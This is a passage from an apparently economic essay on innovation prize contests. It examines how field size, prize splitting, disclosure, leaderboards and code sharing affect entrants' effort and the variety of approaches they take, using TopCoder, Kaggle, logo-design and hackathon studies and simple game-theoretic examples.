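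The third type, the expertise-based project, involves no luck, but some entrants know more than others. An example is adapting an existing production process to a new site. A larger field is more likely to include a real expert. If expertise follows a Gumbel distribution, open entry is best when the distribution's spread is at least half of k.

The ideation result assumes that entrants' luck is independent, which is doubtful if they all use the same approach. Suppose s is 3k, so going from 10 entrants to 100 improves the best solution by 6.9k − 2.2k = 4.7k. If three quarters of the variance in luck comes from an approach that everyone shares, the spread between entrants halves, and the improvement shrinks to 3.5k − 2.2k, or about 1.2k.

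This extension of the model also predicts that entrants who share an approach will each put in twice as much effort, because luck matters less to who wins and effort matters more. But doubling effort adds only 0.7k to the quality of the best of 100 entries, while the lost variety lowers it by 6.9k.

### How programmers responded to additional rivals

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested these ideas with data from TopCoder's regular programming competitions. Several hundred people typically enter each competition, and TopCoder divides them into virtual "rooms" of at most 20, where they compete mainly against each other. Every room gets the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them. Automated tests score the programs.

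The number of rivals varies from room to room, largely because entrants don't arrive in multiples of 20 and some who register don't show up. This let the researchers compare rooms that had the same problem but different numbers of competitors, adjusting for skill ratings. The data cover 645 problems and 9,661 contests, where a contest is one problem in one room.

Each additional rival lowered the average score by about 5 points, compared with a typical room average of 283. The researchers interpret this as reduced effort, which they could not observe directly. Everyone had the same 75 minutes, so reduced effort would have to mean less concentration, not fewer hours. The drop was about the same in contests without cash prizes, so people apparently responded to their chances of winning even when only reputation was at stake.

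By contrast, the best score in the room fell by only an estimated 0.9 points per additional rival, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This fits Terwiesch and Xu's account, in which extra chances of an exceptional solution make up for lower effort.

The results also depended on the type of problem. About half the problems drew on a single area of knowledge and had fairly standard solutions. One asked how many overlapping playing cards it would take to build a bridge of a given length out from the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. Other problems combined several areas. One about strategy in a basketball game required geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it produced a working solution.

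| Effect of one more rival | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in one area | −8.1 points | −5.5 points |
| Problems combining several areas | −2.3 points | +2.2 points |

On problems with standard solutions, adding competitors lowered even the winning score. On problems that combined several areas, it raised the best score but still lowered the average. Boudreau and colleagues consider these combined problems more uncertain because it is less clear which method will work. They recommend open entry only when uncertainty is high.

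The benefit was small. At 2.2 points per rival, going from 15 competitors to 20 would add 11 points to the best score, on problems typically worth between 250 and 1,000 points. The difference between the two types of problem is statistically significant, but the evidence that the best score rises is weaker. The study measured scores, not methods, so it can't confirm that variety caused the improvement, though one participant did report that almost everybody solved a difficult problem differently.

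### Do the strongest entrants respond differently?

Entrants can respond very differently from the average. In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) studied 755 TopCoder contests with cash prizes, in which the site randomly assigned 2,775 people to rooms. They started from a model by Moldovanu and Sela in which entrants differ in ability.

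The model predicts that weak entrants will hardly change their effort when another rival enters, because they had little chance of winning anyway. Entrants in the middle should work less, because the newcomer is likely to be similar in ability and make a close contest harder to win. The strongest entrants will work harder to stay ahead of the larger field, and they have room to do so because they can usually beat the rest without much effort.

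In the data, when the number of competitors rose from 17 to 19, the weakest entrants scored about the same, those in the middle scored worse, and roughly the top 5% scored better.

This may be compatible with the earlier study, in which the best score did not rise overall and scores at the 90th percentile fell more than those at the median. Someone at the 90th percentile is not in the top 5%. A room of 18 people has about one member of that group on average, and with random assignment about 40% of rooms would have none. Stronger effort from the very best people could therefore have little effect on the winning score in a typical room.

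The researchers also used the fitted model to simulate other room sizes. Going from 14 competitors to 25 lowered the average score by 41 points but raised the maximum by 386. The direction is plausible, but the increase in the maximum is far larger than any estimate in the earlier study. Both simulated sizes also fall outside the range of 15 to 20 competitors in the data.

Another simulation divided competitors into two equal groups by ability and gave the upper group seven times as much prize money as the lower one. Compared with an equal split, this raised the maximum score in the upper group by about 1,226 points. Getting that increase from larger prizes alone would have required over 66% more money. A sponsor who wants the best solution might therefore set up a separate contest for strong entrants, although newcomers with no record could find it hard to get in.

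### What might happen with a very large AI prize?

Applying these results to a very large AI prize is an extrapolation. Prizewinners in the 755 TopCoder contests received an average of $110 for 75 minutes' work, while an AI team might work for months and spend a great deal on computing.

A $10 million prize would probably attract the strongest teams, because they have a good chance of winning however high the standard is. Many of them might be companies that already own the necessary computers. The prize might also put off capable teams that expect to lose to these companies and could do better in a smaller contest. Among the teams that enter, the leaders would probably work harder as the field grows, while those in the middle would try less hard. If the leaders all favour the same approach, the sponsor would get a lot of extra work on it and relatively little on anything else.

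*Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020), however, argues that large rewards and long odds encourage competitors, especially weaker ones, to take risks. A small team that cannot refine a standard method as well as a large company might therefore try an unusual one. The paper treats this risk-taking as a problem because it makes the most able people harder to identify. That matters less to a sponsor who wants a good solution and doesn't mind who finds it.

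The value of a large field would also depend on the problem. If nobody knows which method will work, each additional team may find something the others missed. If the task is to gain a few more points with a familiar method, the TopCoder results suggest that more teams could make the winning entry worse.

A sponsor who mainly wants more teams might do better to spend some of the prize money on computing for entrants. Suppose it costs $100,000 to enter. In the free-entry model, a $10 million prize supports 10 teams. A $5 million prize supports about 14 if the sponsor also pays $75,000 of each team's entry cost, for a total of about $6.1 million. But each team would then spend about $330,000 on competing, compared with $900,000 under the $10 million prize.

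Free computing would also attract people with no serious plan to compete, so the sponsor would have to decide which teams deserved it. The sponsor would then be judging approaches in advance, much as a grantmaker does, and might reject the unfamiliar ideas the prize was supposed to attract.

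## When does it pay entrants to choose the same approach?

Prize rules can make the favourite approach the best choice for every entrant, even if they all know that a mix of approaches would be more likely to solve the problem. A game with two approaches shows when this happens and what might change it.

### Two approaches and one prize

Suppose that approach A works with probability 0.6 and approach B works, independently, with probability 0.3. If an approach works, it works for everyone who tries it. Each entrant can pursue only one, everyone knows the odds, and those whose approach works share the prize equally. Each entrant's expected winnings would be the same if one successful entrant, chosen at random, received the whole prize, so the game also describes a winner-take-all contest in which all successful entrants are equally likely to finish first.

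With two entrants, each can expect the following share of the prize:

| An entrant's own choice | Rival chooses A | Rival chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.15 |

If both entrants choose A, which works with probability 0.6, each expects to win 0.30 of the prize on average. An entrant who switches to B expects only 0.21, winning the whole prize if B works and A fails (probability 0.12) and half of it if both work (probability 0.18). A is also the better choice if the rival chooses B, so both entrants choose A regardless of what they expect the other to do.

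The sponsor would prefer the two entrants to try different approaches. If both choose A, they solve the problem 60% of the time. If one chooses A and the other B, they fail only when both approaches fail, which has probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so they solve it 72% of the time. But the entrant who switched to B would lose 0.09 of the prize on average, while the other would gain 0.21. Both therefore stay with A, which is herding even though neither is copying the other.

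A becomes less attractive as more people choose it. If n entrants all choose A, each expects to win 0.6/n of the prize, and one who switches to B expects 0.12 + 0.18/n. With three entrants, staying with A is better (0.20 against 0.18). With four, switching is better (0.165 against 0.15), so one entrant chooses B and the chance of a solution rises to 72%. A second entrant joins B only once there are nine entrants. In a very large field, about two ninths choose B.

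More generally, let s be the share of the prize that an entrant gets when its rivals succeed too. Staying on A with everyone else is worth 0.6s, and moving to B alone is worth 0.12 + 0.18s. Moving therefore pays if s is less than 2/7, or about 29%. An even split gives each entrant 50% with two entrants, 33% with three and 25% with four, so moving starts to pay when there are four. A sponsor who wants variety has to make the prize for succeeding alongside others small compared with the prize for succeeding alone.

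Entrants who disagree about the odds may choose different approaches without any such incentive. If one rival has chosen A, B is the better choice for any entrant who puts B's chance of working above 43%. Outsiders to a field may rate B that highly more often than people who share the same training, which is another reason to advertise a problem widely.

### Why the size of the prize cancels out

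Prize size doesn't affect these choices as long as the number of entrants is fixed and both approaches cost the same. With two entrants and a $1 million prize, each entrant's expected winnings are $300,000 if both choose A. An entrant who switches to B expects $210,000. With a $10 million prize, the figures are $3 million and $2.1 million. A is still the better choice, and switching to B now reduces expected winnings by $900,000 instead of $90,000.

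Lemus and Temnyalov (2023), in *Diversification and Information in Contests*, reach a similar result in a model where entrants can divide their spending among several technologies, only one of which will turn out to be the best. A technology with a 60% chance of being the best receives 60% of all spending. A larger prize makes entrants spend more but doesn't change how they divide it.

A larger prize can still help by attracting more entrants. Suppose it costs $10,000 to enter the two-approach game. A $55,000 prize draws three entrants, who all choose A. A $65,000 prize draws a fourth, who chooses B, raising the chance of a solution from 60% to 72%. A fifth entrant adds nothing, because both approaches already have someone working on them. If a third approach, C, worked with probability 0.15, nobody would try it until there were 13 entrants. That would take a prize of about $180,000, and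 the chance of a solution would rise only to about 76%.

A larger prize can also cover the extra cost of an unusual approach. With four entrants, the first to move to B gains 1.5% of the prize, so if B costs $15,000 more than A, the move pays only if the prize is above $1 million. With two or three entrants, no prize is large enough, because B is worth less than A even before the extra cost.

The effect reverses if the favourite approach costs more, as it might in an AI contest if it needs a lot of computing. Suppose two entrants are competing and A costs $50,000 more than B. With a $500,000 prize, the advantage of joining a rival on A is worth only $45,000, so one entrant chooses B. Doubling the prize to $1 million raises that advantage to $90,000, so both choose A and the chance of a solution falls from 72% to 60%.

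### Does competition produce too little variety?

In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) make the classic argument that it pays entrants to choose the same approach. They ask whether competition between research teams leads to more duplicate discoveries than is good for society. In their model, two teams each choose a project from a line. Projects close together on the line tend to succeed or fail together, and projects far from the middle are more unusual and cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the team that produces it receives its full value.

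Dasgupta and Maskin prove that the teams choose projects that are too similar. When a team chooses a project less like its rival's, the rival becomes more likely to succeed if the team fails. This is good for society, but the team loses by the move and the rival gains, just as the entrant who switched to B lost 0.09 of the prize while the other gained 0.21. They reach the same conclusion for projects that can only succeed or fail, even if the winner doesn't receive the full social value of the result. In that version, their equations imply that the bias shrinks as the reward for succeeding alone grows relative to the reward for succeeding together.

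They also find that, under certain conditions, competition makes teams take too much risk. In their example, a firm can replace a project whose quality will fall between 4 and 5 with one whose quality will fall between 3 and 6, while its rival keeps a project in the narrower range. If every value in a range is equally likely, switching is worth about 0.28 to the firm but only 0.22 to society, because the other 0.06 is the rival's loss. If switching cost 0.25, the firm would therefore do it even though the cost exceeds the benefit to society.

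A winner-take-all contest may therefore attract projects that are risky but too similar. Anyone testing the theory has to measure risk and similarity separately, because ten teams can all choose the same risky approach.

Philosophers of science have often been more favourable to competition. Philip Kitcher, in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), argues that a desire for fame can improve how scientists divide themselves among methods. Four scientists who each back the method most likely to work will all choose A, but if they want credit, one of them moves to B. Kitcher's argument is compatible with Dasgupta and Maskin's, because competition can do worse than an ideal planner but better than a community in which everyone chooses the same method because the best available evidence favours it.

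Michael Strevens builds on Kitcher's work in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), where he asks why science gives nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. If the sponsor in the two-approach game paid a separate full prize for each approach that worked, a third of entrants in a large field would choose B, since it is half as likely to work as A. With a single prize, only two ninths do. Strevens defends this shift towards the likelier approach, arguing that a second discovery of the same thing is usually worth little to society. His argument is strongest when an approach becomes more likely to succeed as more people work on it. That isn't so in the two-approach game, where one entrant is enough to give an approach its full chance of success.

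Kleinberg and Oren (2011), in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, model researchers who choose projects and compete for credit with others on the same project. If credit is proportional to a project's importance and successful researchers share it equally, their choices are generally not the best for society. Unequal credit can correct this if it follows the right pattern. It can take either of two forms that people often complain about in science: giving some questions more credit than they deserve, or giving famous researchers too much credit for joint discoveries.

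The two-approach game shows how favouritism could help. Suppose one of the two entrants is famous and takes the whole prize if both succeed. The less famous entrant expects nothing from A and 0.12 of the prize from B, so they choose B, and their work adds the same 0.12 to the chance of a solution. No sensible sponsor would announce that a named entrant wins all ties, but differences in ability can have the same effect. A small team that expects to beat a large company less than 29% of the time when both use a working method would do better to choose B.

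Igor Letina's *The road not taken* derives conditions under which a market explores too few approaches, the right number or too many. It also finds that tougher competition between firms selling the resulting products reduces duplication and increases variety. This makes sense if firms with equally good products undercut each other's prices, because a firm then earns much less from success when a rival also succeeds.

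In Lemus and Temnyalov's model, entrants can also be either too spread out or too concentrated. Suppose technology A has a 60% chance of being the best and B a 40% chance, so entrants put 60% of their spending into A. If extra work on a technology keeps adding value (the value of the result grows with the square root of total spending), the sponsor would want about 69% on A, so entrants are too spread out. If extra work soon stops helping (in one of their examples, the value quickly approaches a ceiling), the sponsor would want about 57% on A, so entrants are too concentrated.

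The disagreement is largely about how much extra work on a popular approach is worth. Dasgupta and Maskin assume two teams and count only the better result, so there is little reason for both to choose the same approach. But if a method needs thousands of hours of testing by many people before it works, a sponsor may reasonably want most entrants to work on it.

### Can prize rules buy variety?

The most direct solution is to pay more for the neglected approach. With two entrants, the sponsor would have to pay at least 43% more than normal for success with B to make B worth choosing. Lemus and Temnyalov observe that almost no contest makes the prize depend on the technology, and that such a rule may be hard to write into a contract. The sponsor would have to list the approaches in advance and know which ones entrants were neglecting, and a sponsor who knew that could instead give someone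 a grant to try B.

Attracting more entrants doesn't require this knowledge, but it may add little variety. Erat and Krishnan, in *Managing Delegated Search Over Design Spaces*, model contests for open-ended design problems and find that entrants cluster in certain regions of the possible solutions. The breadth of the search grows only with the logarithm of the number of entrants, so going from 100 entrants to 1,000 adds as much breadth as going from 10 to 100. If the number of entrants also grows with the square root of the prize, as in the free-entry model, each of these tenfold increases requires a prize 100 times larger.

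The worked example suggests why. Entrants take up the most promising approaches first. Each remaining approach is less likely to succeed, so no one tries it until there are more entrants. Someone tries B once there are four entrants, but no one tries C, the third approach, until there are 13.

Erat and Krishnan also give rules of thumb for how many awards to offer, how large to make them and how precisely to specify the problem, depending on how open-ended and uncertain it is. In the two-approach game, splitting the prize can reduce variety. Suppose the sponsor offers four entrants two prizes, each worth half the money. No entrant can win both, and the sponsor keeps any prize that nobody earns. If all four choose A, each expects 0.15 of the money, as before. But an entrant who succeeds alone with B gets half the money instead of all of it, so the expected payoff from moving to B drops from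 0.165 to 0.105. All four stay on A, and the chance of a solution falls back to 60%. Splitting might still help if it attracted enough additional entrants, since a larger field makes A less rewarding.

Letina and Schmutzler (2019), in *Inducing Variety*, study which contest is best for a buyer when nobody knows which approach will work. They point out that variety gives the buyer an option, because the buyer can see the results and then take the best one. For example, when a 1973 war showed that US aircraft were vulnerable to radar-guided missiles, General Dynamics worked on electronic countermeasures while three other companies tried to build planes that radar would barely detect.

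In the model with two equally able suppliers, the best contest for the buyer is a "bonus tournament", in which each supplier may ask for only one of two prices, low or high. Under some conditions, this rule produces the amount of variety that is best for society.

This arrangement encourages variety because a supplier who succeeds alone can charge more. Suppose that the two prices are $100,000 and $190,000, that a solution is worth more than either, and that each supplier can see whether the other has succeeded before naming a price. If both succeed, their solutions are equally good, so the buyer takes the cheaper one. Both therefore ask for $100,000, and each has an even chance of getting it. If both asked for $190,000, each could expect $95,000 and would do better to ask for $100,000 and win for certain. A supplier who succeeds alone cannot be undercut and asks for $190,000.

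Success is now worth $50,000 to a supplier if both succeed and $190,000 if it succeeds alone. The ratio is 26%, below the 29% at which choosing different approaches starts to pay. If both suppliers choose A, each expects $30,000. A supplier that switches to B expects 0.12 × $190,000 + 0.18 × $50,000 = $31,800. The suppliers therefore choose different approaches, and the chance of a solution rises to 72%.

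The variety is expensive in this example. With a fixed $100,000 prize, both suppliers would choose A and succeed 60% of the time, so the buyer would pay $60,000 on average. The bonus tournament costs $120,600 on average and raises the chance of success by 12 percentage points, which is worth the extra money only if a solution is worth more than about $505,000.

Most prize contests don't ask entrants to name a price, but a sponsor might imitate the rule by paying a bonus to a winner who beats the runner-up by a wide margin, since two entrants with the same method are less likely to finish far apart. But a large gap can also come from better execution, so the bonus would partly reward teams that could afford more testing or larger models.

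### How much should the sponsor reveal?

Sponsors influence entrants' choice of approach through what they publish as well as what they pay. In a machine-learning contest, for example, entrants can try different methods on the public data to see which look promising. Lemus and Temnyalov ask how much a sponsor should reveal when it doesn't know the best method either.

Suppose the sponsor of the two-approach game runs a small trial of A, which is equally likely to go well or badly. A's chance of working is 0.75 if the trial goes well and 0.45 if it goes badly. The sponsor must decide before seeing the result whether to publish it.

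With two entrants, success rises from 60% if the sponsor says nothing to an average of about 68% if the sponsor publishes the trial result. After a good trial, both entrants choose A and succeed 75% of the time. After a bad one, A is no longer attractive enough for both, so one chooses B and they succeed 61.5% of the time.

With four entrants, publishing lowers the chance of success. If the sponsor publishes nothing, one of the four chooses B, and the chance of success is 72%. A good trial result would draw that entrant back to A. The chance would again be 75% after a good result and 61.5% after a bad one, or 68% on average. The information is as accurate as it was in the smaller field, but here it removes variety.

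| | Sponsor says nothing | Sponsor publishes the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Two entrants | 60% | 68% |
| Four entrants | 72% | 68% |

Lemus and Temnyalov find a similar pattern in their model. Under conditions they consider mild, a sponsor should reveal less when there are more contestants or the prize is larger. Both changes increase total spending on every technology, so directing even more of it to the favourite matters less. In one example, there are five contestants and a test that identifies the better of two technologies 75% of the time. The sponsor should reveal everything if the prize is 60% of the most a solution can be worth, something if it is 80%, and nothing if it is 100%.

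A sponsor with conclusive evidence should always publish it, because there is then no reason to explore anything else. Good information can also replace some of the prize money. In another example, the best prize falls from 0.356 when the sponsor can reveal nothing to 0.321 when it can choose what to reveal, and the sponsor ends up about 13% better off.

This advice is hard to apply. The sponsor must commit to a policy before knowing the result, and entrants must draw the right conclusions from what they see. The result on prize size also covers only two technologies. And a sponsor can't withhold what entrants already know from published research or learn from one another during the contest. But the theory gives sponsors a reason to hesitate before publishing a strong starting solution. Such a solution may help a small field whose entrants don't know where to start concentrate on something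 workable, but a large, well-funded field may not need the direction.

### An experiment with single and shared prizes

In the two-approach game, a single prize encourages entrants to try B and a split prize discourages them. The closest test is a field experiment by Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020), reported in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*. In April 2019 they ran a weekend software contest with Thermo Fisher Scientific, a life sciences company, in the Mexican state of Baja California. Entrants had 54 hours to design a way for small clinics and laboratories to access expensive medical equipment.

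The 184 people who signed up entered as 93 individuals and 39 teams of two or three. After registration closed, the researchers randomly assigned these 132 entrants to two contests, with 66 in each. Each contest had $15,000 in prizes, about 79% of a year's pay for a software developer in Mexico. One gave the whole amount to the best project. The other paid ten prizes, from $6,000 for first place to $600 for each of the last six. Nobody knew when they signed up which rule they would face, so a difference between the two groups as a whole can't be explained by entrants choosing the rule they preferred.

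Three of six expert judges scored each project without knowing which contest it came from. One of the five criteria was novelty, scored from 1 (already on the market) to 5 (so creative that the judge was almost sure nobody else had thought of it). The researchers then ranked each judge's scores and averaged the ranks to measure novelty and overall quality, again on scales from 1 to 5.

| | Single prize | Ten prizes | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
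|---|---|---|---|
| Share of entrants who submitted a project | 33% | 30% | 71% |
| Novelty | 3.21 | 2.61 | 4% |
| Overall quality | 2.78 | 2.43 | 23% |

Projects under the single prize were almost 25% more novel. Their overall quality was also higher, but chance could easily explain that difference. The single prize did not discourage people from submitting, even though most respondents to a later survey said they preferred several prizes.

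This fits the idea that a single prize encourages people to take risks. Only 20 entrants submitted a project in the ten-prize contest, so half of them won something. An ordinary but competent project had a good chance of earning at least $600. In the single-prize contest, the same project would probably earn nothing, so an entrant had less to lose by trying something strange.

But the experiment doesn't show that the single prize produced more variety. The judges compared each project with products on the market, not with the other entries. If all 22 projects in the single-prize contest had used the same new idea, they could all have scored well. A judge who read 21 projects might have marked down an idea that kept coming up, however. In Dasgupta and Maskin's terms, the result supports the prediction that competition encourages risk but leaves open whether it makes projects too similar. Testing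 that would require sorting the entries by approach and counting them.

The evidence for risk-taking is also limited, since it comes from only 42 projects. Novelty was the only one of the five criteria that differed significantly, although the researchers had singled it out in advance. If risk-taking explains the gap, one might expect a larger gap among people who tolerate risk well. It was slightly larger for them, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

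Because only a third of entrants submitted anything, the two sets of projects may also have come from different kinds of people. Teams were about 50% more likely to submit under the single prize. Adjusting for this and other characteristics leaves the novelty gap at about 0.69 points, so a different mix of teams and individuals probably doesn't explain it. *The Size of the Prize Affected Technology Innovation Competition* (2020), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary for general readers, attributes the gain in novelty to teams. The gain was larger for teams (0.66 points) than for individuals (0.39), but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 62% of the time.

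Since entrants signed up before learning the prize rule, the experiment can't show whether announcing a single prize would have kept some of them away. An experiment by Bol, LaViers and Sandvik, *The Creativity Contest*, comes closer to answering this. They asked online workers who take surveys for pay to invent new "attention checks", questions that reveal whether a respondent is reading carefully. They randomly offered some workers a contest with one $100 prize and others a contest with ten $10 prizes, and told them the prizes before they decided whether to take part.

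Ten prizes attracted more participants, but average scores for novelty and creativity were about 8% lower, and usefulness did not change. Participants also put in less effort on average, so the lower scores may have come from less work on each idea as well as less willingness to take risks. The stakes were small, and Bol and colleagues measured the quality of ideas rather than their variety.

The two experiments suggest that splitting a fixed budget somewhat reduces novelty, and the second suggests that it may also attract more participants. Splitting the budget could still be worthwhile if the additional participants brought different approaches.

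## What happens when entrants can see each other's scores and work?

In the two-approach game, entrants choose once and cannot see each other's progress. Entrants in many real contests can see more. They can see from a leaderboard how far behind the leader they are, but not how the leader got there. When work is published, for example as a program that anyone can download, they can also see what to copy. Scores mainly affect whether people keep working and how much risk they take, while published work can lead them to change approach.

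### How copying can spread the wrong method

Suppose one of two methods, A or B, is better, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Entrants choose a method one after another. Before choosing, each runs a small private trial that points to the better method 70% of the time. Each can also see which methods earlier entrants chose, but not those entrants' trial results.

The first entrant follows their own trial. So does the second, because even if the two trials disagree, the evidence is evenly balanced. If both choose A, the third entrant knows that two trials favoured A. A single trial favouring B can't outweigh them, so the third entrant chooses A whatever their own trial shows. The fourth therefore learns nothing from the third's choice, faces the same decision, and also chooses A, as does everyone after that.

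Economists call this an information cascade. People ignore their own evidence and follow earlier choices, even though each of them is reasoning correctly.

If the first two entrants disagree, their trials cancel out and the next two start over. Two trials are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09, so the cascade settles on the worse method about 16% of the time (0.09/0.58). If 100 entrants published their trial results instead, most of the results would favor the worse method less than once in 10,000 times.

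Cascades arise when entrants see each other's choices without the evidence behind them. A contest that publishes both programs and scores is less vulnerable, because entrants can see how well each method has done. But an early score doesn't show how good a method could become with more work. An unfamiliar approach that starts badly may never get that work, especially if one entrant would have to do it and everyone else could copy the result. Even when a cascade leads entrants to the better method, the sponsor has nobody working on the other one.

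### Logo designers with a close rival

Gross (2018), in *Creativity Under Fire*, studied entrants who could see how strong their competitors were but could not easily copy them. His sample was 122 contests from an online platform where businesses and non-profit organisations commission logos. The average contest offered $250 to a single winner, lasted eight days and drew 96 designs from 33 designers.

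Sponsors could rate designs from one to five stars during the contest. Designers saw their own ratings, a gallery of rival designs and the number of designs at each rating, but not which rival designs had the high ratings. The platform banned copying. Sponsors gave fewer than three five-star ratings per contest on average. Gross estimates that one five-star design raises a designer's chance of winning as much as 12 four-star designs do.

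Gross measured originality with software that compares the basic shapes in two images and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. Two logos that shared a circular frame but otherwise looked quite different scored 0.31, while two that differed mainly in their lettering scored 0.71. He compared each new design with the same designer's best-rated earlier work in that contest.

After a first five-star rating, a designer's next entry was usually a near copy of the successful design. Its similarity score rose by about 0.9 points relative to entries from designers with low ratings. The increase was roughly half as large if a rival also had a five-star design. Additional five-star rivals made no further difference.

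These figures leave out people who stopped submitting, so Gross also estimated what a designer with a five-star rating does near the end of a contest. With no five-star rivals, the designer has a 46% chance of adapting an earlier design and then continuing. With one, the chance of trying an original design and continuing peaks at 52%. With three or more, there is a nearly 70% chance that the designer's next entry is their last.

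Gross's model offers an explanation. A designer's chance of winning is the total quality of their designs divided by the total quality of everyone's. Suppose a designer has one design of quality 1 and can add another. A small variation on the first design also has quality 1. An original design has a 30% chance of quality 9 and a 70% chance of quality 1/9. With a $250 prize, the second design adds the following amount to expected winnings:

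| Total quality of rivals' designs | Variation | Original design |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $33 | $25 |
| 5 | $30 | $40 |
| 100 | $2 | $6 |

A designer who is well ahead has little to gain from a much better design, so a safe variation pays more than a risky original design. The original design is worth the risk when rivals are stronger. It is still better than a variation when competition is overwhelming, but the designer does better to quit if it takes $10 worth of time.

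This explanation holds only if original designs are better on average but less predictable. Sponsors' ratings couldn't confirm this for the best designs, because nothing can score above five stars. Gross hired professional designers to rate all 316 five-star designs on a ten-point scale. They rated the original designs about half a standard deviation higher than the variations, and disagreed more about the original designs.

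The evidence that competition caused the change is fairly good, although Gross did not run an experiment. Sponsors rated designs at irregular times, so he could compare designers who already knew about a top-rated rival with those who didn't. New designs were not correlated with ratings that sponsors had not yet given, which makes it less likely that a hidden factor influenced both the ratings and the designs.

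However, Gross mainly measured whether designers repeated themselves, rather than whether their work resembled other designers'. Designers don't seem to have resembled one another much. Even at the 90th percentile, similarity to rivals' best-rated designs was only 0.27, compared with about 0.75 for similarity to a designer's own earlier work. Gross also found no sign that designers imitated highly rated rival designs, probably because they didn't know which designs those were. A sponsor might therefore encourage bolder work by revealing how strong the competition is without revealing which entries are winning.

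### Does a public leaderboard help?

Machine-learning contests usually show everyone's scores, which could encourage entrants or put them off. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) tried to find out which effect is larger, using the same 57 Kaggle contests as in their work on interim prizes. All of these contests had a public leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall estimated a model of competitors' decisions and used it to simulate the contests without one.

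In the model, a competitor who can't see rivals' scores stops once their own score is high enough that another attempt no longer seems worth making. They may stop too early because they don't realise that somebody else is ahead. A leaderboard shows them that they are behind, but it may also show them that the leader is too far ahead to catch.

On average, hiding the leaderboard reduces the number of submissions by about a fifth and the best score by 1.7%. The drop in submissions comes mainly from stronger competitors. But in about 20% of the contests, the best score is higher without a leaderboard.

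Leaderboards increase submissions most when each attempt is expensive relative to the prize, or when strong competitors' scores vary widely. Lemus and Marshall suggest that scores may vary widely when a problem has many possible approaches. If so, leaderboards may do most to keep people working in the contests where sponsors most want variety.

In an experiment with 44 student contests on Kaggle, a randomly chosen half had a public leaderboard. The contests with a leaderboard received significantly more submissions and had higher best scores. This result is more convincing than the simulations alone because it doesn't depend on the model's assumptions about how people decide when to stop.

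Neither result shows much about variety of approach. Lemus and Marshall use the total number of submissions as a stand-in for diversity, although one team's submissions may all be similar. A team that sees a leaderboard might abandon an unfamiliar method that scores badly at first, or it might try something riskier because it is behind, as the close rivals did in the logo contests. Counting submissions can't show which of these happened.

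The effect may also depend on whether people have already committed to taking part. On Taskcn, a strong early entry reduced the number of valid translations from people who could easily move on to another task. By contrast, in the design contest experiment in *How Does Past Performance of Competitors Influence Designers’ Cognition, Behaviors, and Outcomes?*, participants worked harder when they learned that past competitors had been strong than when they learned that those competitors had been weak.

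A sponsor could also delay revealing contestants' progress. Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2026), in *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, derive the best way to combine a fixed prize with feedback to maximise total effort. In their design, the sponsor withholds feedback in an early phase, during which everyone keeps working, and then reveals each success immediately. The prize works like a raffle in which people who succeed early get more tickets. The design is not meant to increase variety, but the early phase without feedback might also give people time to develop an unusual approach before an unfavourable comparison discourages them.

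### An experiment with shared code

*“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) reports a two-week TopCoder contest that tested what happens when entrants can see each other's work as well as their scores. Entrants wrote programs to identify the gene segments that make up a genetic sequence, a problem supplied by researchers at Harvard Medical School. An automated system scored each program on accuracy and speed.

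After 733 people signed up, Boudreau and Lakhani sorted them by skill rating and randomly divided people of similar skill among three groups. In the first group, all code stayed hidden until the end. In the second, members could see each submitted program and its score immediately. In the third, code was hidden for the first week and shared during the second. People in the hidden-code group could still see each other's scores, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of sharing work.

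Three experts with doctorates then examined all 654 submissions and recorded which of ten programming techniques each used. Boudreau and Lakhani counted each distinct combination of techniques as an approach. The final scores in the table are scaled so that the best is 100.

| | Code hidden | Hidden for one week, then shared | Code shared throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
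| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| 90th percentile of final scores | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Sharing code reduced participation and the number of approaches but produced a much better winning program. Nearly everyone who submitted in the shared-code group read other people's programs, an average of about 34 each. Their scores tended to rise together as they built on the same work. In the hidden-code group, scores moved independently, and people spent a lot of time on approaches that did not do well.

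The best-of-many calculation leaves out the benefit of reuse, where one person's discovery improves later entries. At least on this problem, the shared-code group gained more from reuse than it lost from reduced variety.

The drop from 27 approaches in the hidden-code group to 19 in the shared-code group is hard to interpret, because the shared-code group made fewer than a third as many submissions and tried more approaches per submission. A fairer comparison is the chance that two submissions picked at random use the same approach, which was about 15% in the shared-code group and 10% in the hidden-code group. Sharing therefore seems to have caused some convergence, though entrants still used a variety of methods.

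Boudreau and Lakhani also ranked each approach by the best score anyone achieved with it. Every submission in the shared-code group used an approach from the top half of this ranking. This suggests that people avoided weak approaches, but it is partly a result of the ranking method, because the group's own high scores raised the ranking of the approaches it used.

The fall in participation also has more than one possible explanation. People may have been reluctant to write code that rivals could immediately take, or the different prize rules may have discouraged them. In the hidden-code group, all the money went to the best programs, while in the shared-code group, half went to people whose earlier code the winners credited. The top prize for a finished program each week was therefore $250 in the shared-code group, instead of $500.

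Submissions fell by two thirds, but average working time among those who answered a survey fell much less, from 14.1 hours to 10.0. Someone who can read other people's programs has less need to test every idea personally, so a drop in submissions doesn't imply an equal drop in effort.

The biggest weakness is that only one group worked under each rule. Hundreds of people took part, but when people can copy each other, one brilliant program or an unlucky early choice can affect the whole group. A second shared-code group might have settled on a worse approach. The group that began sharing after a week gives some reassurance, because it fell between the other two on participation, approaches and best score. Boudreau and Lakhani caution that sharing will not always produce better solutions.

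### Which contests should share work?

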